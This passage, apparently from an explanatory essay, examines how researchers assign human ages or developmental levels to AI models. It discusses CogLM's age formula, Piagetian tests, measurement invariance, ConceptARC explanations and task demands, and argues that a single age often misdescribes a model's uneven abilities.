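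The simplest layout, for 69 competition tasks, includes two abilities, getting to distant food and seeing small food. In a simplified version, the chance that the agent covers the distance follows the Rasch formula and depends only on m, the agent's navigation ability minus the distance. A similar formula gives the chance that the agent sees the food, using its visual ability and the smallness of the food. The agent needs to do both, so the layout multiplies the two chances.

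A hypothetical agent has a navigation ability of 2.5 and a 50 per cent chance of seeing the food. If the food is at a distance of 1.5, m is 1 and the agent has a 73 per cent chance of managing the distance, so its chance of success is 0.73 × 0.50, or about 37 per cent. At a distance of 3.5, m is −1, the chance of managing the distance drops to 27 per cent, and the chance of success drops to about 13 per cent. Changing the size of the food would instead alter the chance of seeing it. With enough tasks of different kinds, the computer can estimate the two abilities separately. The full layout also allows for food behind the agent, a preference for left or right, and random variation.

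One real competitor, Juohmaru, passed 54 per cent of the tasks and failed more often as the food got smaller or further away. The method estimated its navigation ability at 2.5 on a scale up to 5.3 and its vision at 0.9 on a scale up to 1.9, with wide margins of error. Another agent, sparklemotion, passed 36 per cent, but its success depended little on how demanding the task was. The method estimated its navigation ability at only 0.4 and attributed more of its results to chance. Average scores would have suggested that sparklemotion had about two-thirds of Juohmaru's ability.

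These numbers refer to distances and sizes in the arena, so they do not depend on who else took the test. Researchers using the Rasch model or similar models usually estimate item difficulty from a whole population, and for AI systems that population keeps changing. The profile also predicted results on new tasks better than the average score did, especially for agents with middling scores.

The researchers checked the method on object permanence by splitting into two teams. One invented 30 artificial agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and the other tried to identify those strengths and weaknesses from the test results alone. The second team described about three-quarters of the agents correctly. It was good at recognising agents that had object permanence but failed the tests because of some other weakness. However, it could not spot the "fraudsters", which followed rules such as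 going to the place where the food was last seen.

As with Clever Hans, the true explanation was not among those considered. Researchers therefore still need tasks on which an agent that understands hidden objects would behave differently from one that only goes to where an object was last seen.

### What a ranking would need

All these studies can support claims about particular abilities. For example, the competition's best agents were as good as children at fetching visible food but worse at getting around barriers. Claude Opus 4.7 could keep track of which arms of a text maze it had visited. To rank a system among ages or species, researchers also need comparable results from children or animals on the same tasks.

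*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models reason about other people's choices, using rock-paper-scissors and a game in which an employee decides whether to work while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 adapted better than people to rock-paper-scissors opponents of differing sophistication. But the games come from economics, and the human players were adults aged 18 to 36, so the results don't show whether GPT-5 is ahead of a chimpanzee or an eight-year-old child. The study's method of inferring a player's strategy needs only a record of choices, so it could in principle work for animals.

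The Animal-AI arena is a better place to collect the missing data. Its designers kept the controls simple enough for children and primates, and primates have already navigated a different virtual world. A useful study would give the same detour tasks to animals, agents and children of a wider range of ages, after each had learned the controls equally well. If the children's scores rose with age and the same versions were difficult for the agents and the children, one could reasonably say, for example, that an agent goes round barriers about as well as a four-year-old. That age would apply only to detours, and the equivalent age for finding hidden food might be quite different.

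## How does a study give a model an age?

Researchers usually give a test to people whose ages they know, work out how scores rise with age, and find the age that matches a model's score. The claim that GPT-4 reasons about other people's beliefs like a six-year-old came from a simple version of this method that used one kind of task. *CogLM*, which gave GPT-4 an age of 20.0 years, used ten kinds of question and a formula. Its scores are public, so anyone can examine how they produce that age.

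### From answers to an age

Wang and colleagues started with twelve abilities from Piaget's theory and dropped two, reflexes and sensorimotor skills, because a text-only model cannot show them. More than 20 people with a background in psychology or AI then wrote 1,220 multiple-choice questions about the other ten abilities. Of these, 150 are for the first stage, 200 for the second, 310 for the third and 560 for the fourth.

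To link scores to ages, the researchers gave people aged 6 to 20 a shorter version with ten questions per ability. They collected 207 questionnaires and discarded those completed in under ten minutes, which left 141.

The questions have between two and five options, so guessing works better on some than on others. The researchers corrected for this by scoring each answer as

score = (c − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

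where k is the number of options and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer always scores 1. A wrong answer scores −1 if there were two options and −1/3 if there were four, so a person who guesses will average about 0. An average below zero means that the test taker did worse than guessing.

The researchers then averaged the scores for each of the four stages, S1 to S4, and used linear regression to turn the averages into an age:

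age = b + w1·S1 + w2·S2 + w3·S3 + w4·S4

Wang and colleagues used regression to find the constant b and the four weights that make the squared differences between predicted and real ages as small as possible. They fitted the formula to 80 per cent of the questionnaires and tested it on the rest, which came from about 28 people. The formula put those people in nearly the right order of age, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be perfect.

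The weights are in the ratio 1 : 2.6 : 1.4 : 2.5. Fitting the formula to the published scores and ages of the models gives their approximate values:

age ≈ 3.65 + 2.56·S1 + 6.67·S2 + 3.59·S3 + 6.41·S4

GPT-4 averaged 0.967, 0.932, 0.826 and 0.733 on the four stages. Its calculated age is therefore 20.0 years, the sum of 3.65, 2.47, 6.21, 2.97 and 4.70.

### A 20-year-old without object permanence

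The fitted formula gives ages quite different from those Piaget's stages imply. According to those stages, a test taker who had mastered only the first one should come out at about two years old.

| Test taker | Age from the formula | Age in Piaget's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses every answer | 3.7 | Under 2 |
| Perfect on stage 1, guesses the rest | 6.2 | About 2 |
| Perfect on stages 1 and 2, guesses the rest | 12.9 | About 7 |
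| Perfect on stages 1 to 3, guesses stage 4 | 16.5 | About 12 |
| Perfect on everything | 22.9 | Over 12 |
| Guesses stage 1, perfect on the rest | 20.3 | Impossible |

The test taker in the last row does not know whether a covered ball is still there, yet gets a slightly higher age than GPT-4. The formula adds the stage scores together, so a high score on one stage can make up for a low score on another. Losing 50 points in stage one lowers the total as much as losing 20 points in stage four, since 50 × 1 = 20 × 2.5. In Piaget's theory each stage builds on the one before, so skill with hypothetical rules could not make up for lacking object permanence. A study that uses the theory to give ages should at least follow its order, even though psychologists dispute whether children develop in stages at all.

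Probably no real person has such a profile, which helps explain why the formula works fairly well for people. But some models do have odd profiles. *CogLM* gave OPT-6.7B, a small model from 2022, an age of 6.5 years, although the model scored −4.0 per cent on object constancy, the paper's name for object permanence. It got 24 of 50 two-option questions right, about as many as it would by guessing. Infants usually start to find hidden objects before their first birthday. More than half of the model's 6.5 years comes from the formula's constant of 3.65, which a test taker gets just by guessing.

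Nobody in the human sample was older than 20, and no score can produce an age above about 22.9. Wang and colleagues also tested adults for comparison, and the adults' average scores gave an age of 21.5, which is older than anyone in that sample. A 50-year-old with the same scores would also get 21.5. GPT-4's age therefore shows little more than that its total was close to an adult's. Despite the similar totals, GPT-4 scored much lower on planning, with 59.4 per cent compared with the adults' 95.6.

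The age also depends on who was in the sample. The regression estimates the average age of the people in the sample who got a given result, which is not the same as an age-equivalent score. Suppose half of the eight-year-olds and half of the twelve-year-olds in a study get the same score. If the study has equal numbers of both, the average age of the people with that score is 10. If it has three times as many twelve-year-olds, the average is 11. A model with that score would be given an age of 10 in the first case and 11 in the second.

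### Written questions about hidden balls

Wang and colleagues report that people's total scores rose with age, with a correlation of about 0.74, as evidence that their questions match Piaget's theory. A good test of cognitive development should show this pattern, but so would a measure of anything else that increases with age, such as foot length, reading, vocabulary or school mathematics. One question for the concrete operational stage asks for the general formula of the series 2, 5, 8, 11, 14. Another asks when a plane took off if it landed at 10 a.m. after a six-hour flight. Pupils practise such problems at school, so their scores may reflect lessons as much as a new form of thinking.

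The evidence is weakest for the first stage, because the youngest person who took *CogLM* was six, about four years past the end of that stage. The human results can't show that the question about the ball separates infants who have object permanence from those who don't. A toddler who reliably looks under the cloth would still fail the question, because toddlers can't read. Another first-stage question is about the colour of snow, which any text predictor could learn from the phrase "white as snow".

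It is also odd that the second stage has the largest weight. In Piaget's theory, children complete this stage at about seven, so scores on its questions should be a poor guide to teenagers' ages. The questions may also test something that people keep learning, such as the custom of giving roses. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored higher than the adults on the questions about empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because people are somewhat selfish, but a question about which present to buy a cousin may have more than one reasonable answer.

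A model's age also depends on how the questions are asked. Older models that only continue text are bad at following instructions, so the researchers added each option to the question and took the one to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. They also tried lettered options with the smallest OPT model. Its score on questions about meanings, such as the colour of snow, fell from 38.7 per cent to zero, and most of its other scores also fell. By the fitted formula, the same model's age drops from 4.8 years to 2.2.

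One of the study's main findings is less certain as a result. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning to chat with people can improve a model's cognitive abilities. For example, the text-only version of Meta's Llama 2 7B got an age of 7.3, and the version trained for conversation got 10.3. But they gave conversational models instructions and asked them to write an answer, so the testing method changed along with the training. The conversational version also did worse on conservation despite its higher age, scoring −0.2 per cent compared with 20.0 per cent for the text-only version. For the largest Llama 2, the published scores of the two versions are identical on all ten abilities, although the paper describes the conversational one as far better at every stage. One of the two sets of scores is probably a copying error.

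### Why testers of children distrust age scores

A better sample and better questions would not solve every problem, because psychologists have long doubted age-equivalent scores for children. Pearson's *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents* says nobody should use these scores to diagnose a child or decide on a placement. Pearson publishes such tests, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

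Its main example is a vocabulary test on which young children improve quickly and older ones slowly.

| Points on the vocabulary test | Age-equivalent score |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4 years 0 months |
| 55 | 4 years 4 months |
| 165 | 16 years 4 months |
| 170 | 18 years 2 months |

Five more points add four months at the bottom of this range and almost two years at the top. Age-equivalent scores therefore become less reliable as people approach the limit of a test, and some tests stop reporting them. Pearson's example is a writing test that reports none after age 12. *CogLM* treats each point as the same amount of time at every age. That avoids stretching the top of the scale, but the vocabulary test suggests the assumption is wrong.

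An age score also doesn't show how much ordinary children differ. BCcampus' *Plan B*, a chapter from a textbook for psychologists, describes a child of exactly eight whose vocabulary score corresponds to 6 years 10 months. The child is within the average range for eight-year-olds, even though the age score suggests a delay of more than a year. Neighbouring age groups often differ by only a few points. Brookes Publishing's *TILLS Frequently Asked Question* mentions clinical tests on which one or two points can move a child's age score by half a year or more. Rewording the instructions can easily change a model's score by one or two points.

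For machines, the most important warning is that two test takers with the same age score may have different abilities. BCcampus describes a 14-year-old who scores at the level of a 12-month-old but has had 13 more years of experience and is unlikely to behave like an infant. D'Souza, Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues (2026) studied 104 young children with Down syndrome in *The Down Syndrome Profile Emerges Gradually Across Early Development*. They point out that a child with a score of 24 months for understanding language may fail tasks that most two-year-olds pass and pass others that most fail. Some of the children also use signs, which the test doesn't count.

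In the same study, D'Souza and colleagues noticed that parents often judge a child's overall level by how well the child walks and talks. These are relative weaknesses in Down syndrome, so the parents may underestimate what else the child can do. People could easily judge chatbots the same way, but language is usually a chatbot's greatest strength, so they would tend to overestimate its other abilities.

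D'Souza and colleagues still used age-equivalent scores because they can show progress that standard scores can't, especially in the average of a group. A standard score compares a child with others of the same age. Many children with intellectual disabilities get the lowest possible standard score, which can stay the same even as they learn to do more.

*Child development with the D-score* describes an alternative scale for children's milestones, based on the Rasch model. The scale has a constant unit, as height does, so a gain of five points means the same at any age, and it doesn't need an age norm. But it works only if the milestones all measure the same thing, and researchers would have to check separately whether they do in an AI model.

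### One total, several ages

Other researchers have compared models with several age groups on a range of tasks, which is more informative than a single age. In *Species of Mind*, Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2025) gave four chatbots tests that Demetriou's group had used to study human development from early childhood to early adulthood. The broadest test covers reasoning about categories, quantities, causes, space and verbal arguments.

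| Test taker | Correct on the broad test |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 90.4% |
| Gemini | 87.9% |
| Grok 4 | 78.0% |
| University students, aged 20 to 24 | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek | 66.1% |
| 18-year-olds | 56.5% |
| 15-year-olds | 45.9% |

By these totals, three of the four chatbots are beyond university level. But the students did better than the chatbots on visual and spatial tasks, including puzzles that involve completing a pattern of shapes. All four chatbots got perfect scores on a test of spotting errors in Greek sentences, on which children approach the maximum score at about age seven.

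On a simpler puzzle, ChatGPT's performance relative to eight-year-olds depended on the file format. The test taker sees a four-by-four grid and has to work out which shape belongs in one cell, given that each row and column must contain a square, a triangle, a circle and a cross. Eight-year-olds get nearly all of these right. When the researchers uploaded the puzzles as a PDF, ChatGPT and Grok did very badly, while Gemini and DeepSeek responded that the problems were impossible or gave irrelevant answers. When the researchers sent screenshots instead, ChatGPT and Gemini solved every puzzle, Grok improved but stayed below the eight-year-olds, and DeepSeek needed each cell described in words.

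Scores on the broad test also depend on a judgment about which answers are mature. In one question, people living near the site of a planned factory object to it. All four chatbots chose to build it where residents would not object. The scoring key ranks this below building it as planned because the state has a responsibility to the whole country. Only 25 to 30 per cent of older adolescents and college students choose the top-ranked kind of answer on such questions. One can reasonably prefer the chatbots' answer, in which case their lower score reflects a political disagreement rather than a lower level of development.

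In 2025 Demetriou and colleagues described the chatbots as having "savant-like intelligence", meaning they were very strong in some areas and weak in others. The revised version, *Profiles of Mind* (July 2026), omits that phrase from its summary and stresses that mental processes have a very similar structure in humans and models. It still reports that all four chatbots did poorly on visual and spatial tasks. With a gap that large, an average of the strong and weak areas would not accurately describe performance in either.

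### Asking a model to act its age

Shen and colleagues approached age from the other direction, by asking models to perform as if they were 7, 10, 13 or 16. They converted each result on their browser-based intelligence test to a scale on which the average child of the requested age gets 100. About two-thirds of children fall between 85 and 115. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at the youngest and oldest ages:

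| Area | Asked to act 7 | Asked to act 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 180 | 137 |
| Working memory | 180 | 167 |
| Reasoning with pictures and shapes | 70 | 52 |
| Processing speed | 79 | 68 |
| Overall IQ | 131 | 103 |

When asked to answer as a 16-year-old, GPT-5.4 scored far above average in memory and far below average with pictures. The two roughly cancelled out, so its overall IQ of 103 alone would give the false impression that it had convincingly performed as an average 16-year-old. Its overall IQ was higher when it answered as a seven-year-old, mainly because older children need more points for the same IQ. The model earned 53 per cent of the available points as a seven-year-old and 52 per cent as a 16-year-old, so the requested age made almost no difference to its performance.

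Simple requests had seemed to work better in earlier research. *Advanced AI can mimic human development stages, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) reported that models could imitate children's language and understanding, particularly on tests about other people's thoughts. Such tests mostly require language, and a model's training text includes many examples of how children talk. It is harder for a model to imitate the rate at which children forget a list of digits.

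Shen and colleagues therefore designed stricter instructions, based on speech and writing by children and teenagers. These limited a model's vocabulary, its number of reasoning steps and how much it could carry over from one page to the next. Under these instructions, GPT-5.4's share of the points rose with each requested age, from 41 per cent for ages 6 to 8 to 50 per cent for ages 15 to 17. But it still recalled digits perfectly at every age and remained poor at copying block designs. Two models with public weights still showed no clear improvement as the requested age rose.

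Wang and colleagues used age prompting to study how a model's abilities depend on one another. They told GPT-3.5-Turbo, for example, to imagine being a child under two who did not yet understand that objects go on existing out of sight (object permanence). Its scores on more advanced abilities also fell, and the researchers concluded that these abilities depend on the early ones, much as they do in people. A simpler explanation is that the model was good at playing a young child, which would make it fail nearly everything whether or not its abilities depend on one another. The instructions also mentioned Piaget's theory, which was very probably in the training data, so the model could act it out. A useful control would be to ask it to play an adult who lacks only object permanence. If its advanced reasoning still collapsed, the researchers' explanation would be more convincing.

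### Chatbots with dementia

Researchers can use a test for older patients in the same way. In *Age against the machine*, Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024) gave five chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, which doctors use to look for early signs of dementia. A score of 26 or more out of 30 is normal. ChatGPT 4o got 26, ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 25, Gemini 1.5 got 22 and Gemini 1.0 got 16. The researchers diagnosed mild cognitive impairment in most of the chatbots and reported that "older" ones did worse, as older patients do. They wrote that the gap between the two Geminis, released less than a year apart, might be a sign of rapidly progressing dementia.

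The paper appeared in the Christmas issue of the BMJ, a medical journal with a tradition of light-hearted research. Its authors state that they used the medical terms only as metaphors, but Language Log's *Age against the machine* (2025) points out that several news outlets reported the paper as if it were serious.

The joke depends on the same inference that gives a model an age, which is that a machine must be in whatever condition its score would indicate in a person. A low score can be a sign of decline in a patient because most adults could once do these tasks. Gemini 1.0 had never been better at them. Gemini 1.5 was a separate model, not an earlier state of the same one, so comparing the two shows only that the newer model did better.

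The diagnosis also depends on a few debatable points. ChatGPT 4 and Claude each lost two of the six points for knowing the date and where they were. Claude replied that the place would depend on where the user was, which is a sensible answer from a program that runs in a data centre. With those two points, both chatbots would have scored 27 and been classed as healthy. Claude also described the correct path in a puzzle about joining numbers and letters, but got no credit because it could not draw the path.

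In the same year, GPT-4 scored at the level of a 20-year-old on one test and in the range for possible early dementia on another. The tests may both have been marked correctly. The scores conflict only if someone treats each one as a description of the whole system.

### When an age is a fair summary

The best defence of these ages is that readers know what a 20-year-old is like, while few know what 84.7 per cent on *CogLM* means. The ages also rank the four main models in the same order as their average scores, and Wang and colleagues point out that this order matches the models' general performance on other tests. The ages do little harm as a rough way to compare models on one test.

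A model's age becomes misleading when readers use it to predict how well the model performs on particular abilities. Someone who hears that GPT-4 performs like a 20-year-old would expect it to plan about as well as it reasons from given rules, because the adults scored 95.6 per cent on planning and 100 per cent on reasoning from given rules. GPT-4 scored 59.4 and 99.4 per cent. A researcher could check for this problem by calculating an age from some of the abilities and testing how well it predicts the others. If the predictions were about as accurate for models as for people, the age would be a useful summary.

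Giving a model an age is more likely to work for one narrow ability than for a whole mind. Children of the relevant age need to have taken the same test, and children a year or two apart should differ clearly on it. It would help if the model made the same mistakes as children of that age, as well as the same number. The evidence on this is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that more capable vision-language models were closer to people in which questions were hard for them, but how well their wrong answers matched people's varied widely from task to task.

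When those conditions don't hold, a study can report scores instead of an age, such as "GPT-4 scored 59 per cent on planning, and adults scored 96". Readers need no special knowledge to understand this, and users can see from it where the model is likely to need help.

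## Does a test measure the same thing in a model as in a child?

An age-equivalent score makes sense for a model only if the test measures the same ability in the model as in children. Psychologists do not take this for granted even when they give a test to a different group of people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the SAT, an American university entrance exam for older teenagers, which nobody would use to assess young children. A language model differs from a child far more than a teenager does.

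### The evidence behind a test

To show that a test measures an ability, psychologists examine its questions, how people answer them, how the answers relate to one another, and what the scores predict. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) argues that claims about the psychology of language models need new evidence of the same kinds, collected from the models.

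| Evidence | What researchers check | Does a check on children carry over to a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions cover the ability and little else? | Partly, if the model gets the same questions in the same form |
| Response process | Do test takers use the ability to reach their answers? | No, because a model may reach the same answer another way |
| Relations among items | Do answers to questions about the same ability go together? | No, because a model's answers may group differently |
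| Prediction | Do scores predict behaviour outside the test? | No, because the link may hold only for people |

Evidence about a test's content carries over best from children to models, because experts can judge content by reading the questions. But this evidence does not show whether the test still measures the same thing when its form changes, such as when Piaget's search task becomes a written question. Many AI tests also require abilities that their designers did not intend to measure. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) found in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that a set of civil service exam questions described as a test of logical reasoning also requires several other abilities.

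Siegler could study the response process in children by comparing their accounts of how they did sums with how long they took. Models need separate evidence, because his is about children. Lin cites a false-belief task on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5 per cent to zero when an object was on a box instead of in it. A child who passed the original task by thinking about what another person believes should be able to cope with that change.

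Language models' answers also don't correlate with each other in the way people's usually do. Lin cites models that agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts. On some personality questionnaires, models' answers grouped mainly by whether agreeing with an item raised or lowered the score, and much less by the trait the item was meant to measure.

There is less evidence about prediction. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not match their behaviour on practical tasks. They also mention that a judge penalised three American lawyers for citing cases an AI system had invented, although models had by then passed the bar exam. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates the problem. The exam does not need to test whether people make up cases, because those who pass have usually learned not to.

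### Equal ability, equal chances

Measurement invariance is the property that test takers of equal ability have equal chances on each item, whatever group they belong to. For an item with a right answer, the condition is

P(right | θ, g) = P(right | θ)

where θ is the test taker's ability and g is the group, such as children or language models. Once we know a test taker's ability, learning which group they belong to should not change our estimate of their chance of getting the item right.

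Suppose a group of children and a group of models are equally good at addition and take a test of ten sums, eight with small numbers and two with long ones. The models receive the long numbers as the awkward tokens that Voudouris and colleagues described.

| Kind of sum | Number of sums | Children's chance on each | Models' chance on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small numbers | 8 | 80% | 80% |
| Long numbers | 2 | 50% | 20% |
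| **Expected total** | **10** | **7.4 right** | **6.8 right** |

The models score 0.6 points lower than the children, although they can add just as well. If children gain 0.6 points a year on this test, a table of age-equivalent scores would place the models a year too low. In the Rasch model, the long sums are about 1.4 units harder for the models than for the children, so no single difficulty value for those sums fits both groups.

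The test could also overestimate the models' ability if it included sums whose answers they had memorised. If it also included sums that underestimated their ability, the two groups might even get the same total. Equal totals are therefore not evidence of measurement invariance.

Nobody can observe ability (θ) directly, so researchers match test takers by their scores on the rest of the test and look for items on which one group still does better. This method can find two unusual sums in a test of ten, but not a problem that affects every item equally, such as having to read the questions, because no item stands out.

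Sühr and colleagues looked for a difference of this kind on a personality questionnaire. One item asks people how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things, which should reflect open-mindedness. A simple model of the answers is

answer = α + λξ + ε

where ξ is the person's open-mindedness, α is the expected answer when ξ is zero, and ε is everything else that affects the answer. The loading, λ, shows how strongly the answer depends on the trait. It was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring the loadings gives the share of the variation that open-mindedness explains, which is 36 per cent for people and about 6 per cent for GPT-4.

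This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 470 people differed in personality, but the 100 runs all came from the same model, so they differed mainly by chance. A hundred tests of one person might not reproduce the pattern found across 470 people either. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, so the researchers had to leave those items out. They accept that treating one model as a population is debatable, but report that measurement invariance also failed when they varied the runs in other ways, such as by giving the model different personas. The result also concerns personality, so it does not show that tests of reasoning or object permanence fail in the same way.

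Even equal loadings would not be enough to give a model an age. Lin points out that comparing average scores also requires equal values of α or, for ratings, equal thresholds between one answer and the next. The long sums fail a similar condition, because they are harder for models than for children at every level of ability.

### Should researchers stop using human tests?

Sühr and colleagues liken giving an AI system a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead. They think researchers should instead develop tests for AI systems, based on traits that distinguish one system from another.

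They also object that many studies would have found a human-like result whatever the model was like. Personality questionnaires often include pairs of opposite statements, such as one about being talkative and one about being quiet, and reverse the score on one of them. A program that chose "agree a little" every time would then average near the middle of the scale, as most people do. Such a result is therefore poor evidence that a model shares a trait with people.

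Other researchers consider human tests a reasonable place to start. Michael Frank argued for borrowing developmental psychologists' methods in a 2023 essay, and *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* also recommends a paper by Anna Ivanova on how to evaluate models' cognitive abilities. Lin describes how researchers might adapt a human test. They would keep the core of the theory, remove wording that makes sense only for people, and ask about things a model can show in its output. They would then check whether the model's answers are stable over repeated runs and equivalent wordings, and test for measurement invariance before comparing its average with a human one.

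The two sides are closer than the position paper's title suggests. Sühr and colleagues object to inferring a human trait from a score without validating the test again, and Lin would object too. They disagree mainly about whether to start with the human test or a new one. A new test may well predict a model's behavior better, but a developmental scale needs a test that children can also take. If no test can be made to work for both children and models, researchers should give up the comparison.

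Sühr and colleagues also discuss the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's defence of benchmarks. Benchmark scores may mean little in themselves, but the ranking of models often stays the same when researchers build a new version of the test, so benchmarks are useful for choosing between models. However, the rankings are stable only among models with the same training data, which a child and a language model never share.

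### Right answers from unintended rules

Checking the response process is easier if the test taker can explain its answers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) asked three models to explain their answers on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People saw the grids as pictures, while the models got either pictures or tables of numbers, with one number for each colour.

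| Test taker | Correct, grids as numbers | Correct, grids as pictures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% |
| People | – | 73.0% |

In the first column, o3 did slightly better than people. But Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* reports that when the models got a grid right, they stated the intended rule only about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. In the remaining cases, a model's rule either did not fit the examples or fitted them for the wrong reason. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the rarest numbers, put them in order and take the second smallest. This gave the right colour only because of how the colours happened to be numbered.

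Models and people do not always use the rule they state. Beger and colleagues therefore checked whether the stated rules matched the grids, including the wrong ones, and found a match in over 90 per cent of the cases they examined. The gap between 70 and 90 per cent is harder to interpret, because the colour codes gave the models a shortcut that people looking at pictures did not have. With a different code, or none, the models might have stated the intended rule more often.

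With pictures, the accuracy scores understated the models' abstract reasoning, whereas in the other format they overstated it. The models often stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid, partly because they misjudged its size. Letting o3 write and run code raised its score on pictures from 5.6 to 29.2 per cent.

A more demanding test is whether a solver can keep applying its rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same concepts, each with ten grids to solve. The most accurate model tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 per cent of the grids, but each model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. A model with an independent 63 per cent chance on each grid would solve all ten in only about 1 per cent of puzzles. The best models therefore probably had a reliable rule for some puzzles and an unreliable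 one, or none, for many others.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how the models represented the puzzles internally. The representations grouped puzzles mainly by the operation they required, such as recolouring or moving an object, and less by concepts such as "inside and outside". This suggests that the models form general categories, but not the ones the test's designers used to organise the puzzles.

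### What a difficult format can hide

Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for parts of a task that make it harder but do not belong to the ability being tested. A young child may not understand the question or may forget part of it. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the name, so a test that required them to speak would miss what they know.

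Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether task demands reduce performance more in weaker models, as they do in younger children. They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One task was to tell "Rachelle had bought that chair" from "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the easy format, they checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability. In the hard format, they asked the model to answer 1 or 2 to say which sentence was more grammatical.

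The models generally did better in the easy format, and the difference was usually larger for small models. Some of the small ones did little better than guessing when asked directly. Hu and Frank found the same pattern when models had to predict the last word of a passage or complete a pattern of digits. They also tested one model at ten points in its training, and it did well in the easy formats earlier than in the hard ones. When a model seems to acquire an ability therefore depends partly on how researchers test it, as does the age at which infants seem to understand that hidden objects still exist.

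The easy format is not always more accurate, though. Another task asks for the price of a coat that is $10 cheaper than a chair, when buying both would cost $13. The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50. In the easy format, a model passed if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Small models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability, while larger models gave the tempting answer a much higher one. But the small models also gave much higher probabilities to other kinds of unusual answers, so their success was little evidence of careful thought.

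A model that only guessed would also be right about half the time when choosing between two answers and almost never when writing its own, and that gap would look like a hidden ability. The grammar task avoids this problem because guessing gives a score of 50 per cent in both formats, so it is better evidence that task demands can hide a model's abilities.

In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between competence and performance to people and machines. Hu and Frank cite that work among attempts to make comparisons "species-fair". Whether a test is fair depends partly on its purpose. A researcher who wants to know whether a small model has learned English grammar should use the easy format. A school that wants the model to correct essays should test whether it can do so when a teacher asks, because knowledge that the model doesn't use when asked won't help the pupils.

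### Comparing patterns of answers

If a test measures the same thing in people and models, changes to the questions should affect their answers in similar ways. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *CogGym*, using 258 published experiments on everyday reasoning. In some, participants predict what will happen to a moving object, and in others they judge who is to blame for an accident. The researchers gave the experiments to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, keeping the instructions and answer options as close as possible to the originals.

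They measured agreement by R², the squared correlation between the average answers of people and those of a model. It is 1 if the two have a perfect linear relationship and 0 if they have none. For comparison, they also estimated how well one group of people would agree with another.

| Material | Best R² for a model | R² between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
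| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger models generally agreed better with people. But agreement has improved much more slowly than scores in mathematics and programming.

Wu and colleagues think it unlikely that models disagree with people because they reason better. In the 11 experiments with published accuracy figures, people averaged 79 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 73 per cent, and the model tended to agree more with people where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. This evidence is reassuring but covers only 11 of the 258 experiments. Most of the others ask for judgements that have no agreed right answer, such as how much blame someone deserves.

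Poor data from the original studies might also explain the low agreement. To check this, the researchers repeated 15 experiments with 521 new participants. The new human averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the model's disagreement with the human results in these experiments is therefore probably not due to poor data.

R² ignores the overall level of the answers. A model that rated everyone's blame 20 points higher than people did would still get a perfect 1, even though the two averages would not be comparable. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the full spread of answers, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The best models scored 0.10 against people on text, while two groups of people compared with each other would score 0.05.

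An experiment's broad topic poorly predicted how closely a model's answers would match people's. Even within one topic, the same model could match human answers almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another. So evidence that one test of, say, moral judgement works for a model is only weak evidence about other tests of moral judgement.

### Scales based on what a task demands

Researchers can also describe a model's abilities without comparing it with people of any age. Zhou and colleagues defined 18 scales for rating the demands of a question, with a description of each level from 0 to 5 and above. Most of the scales cover abilities, such as logical reasoning, or kinds of knowledge. Others cover other features that make a question harder, such as how long it takes or how unlikely it is to have appeared elsewhere. A standard false-belief question might be at level 4 for understanding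 other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

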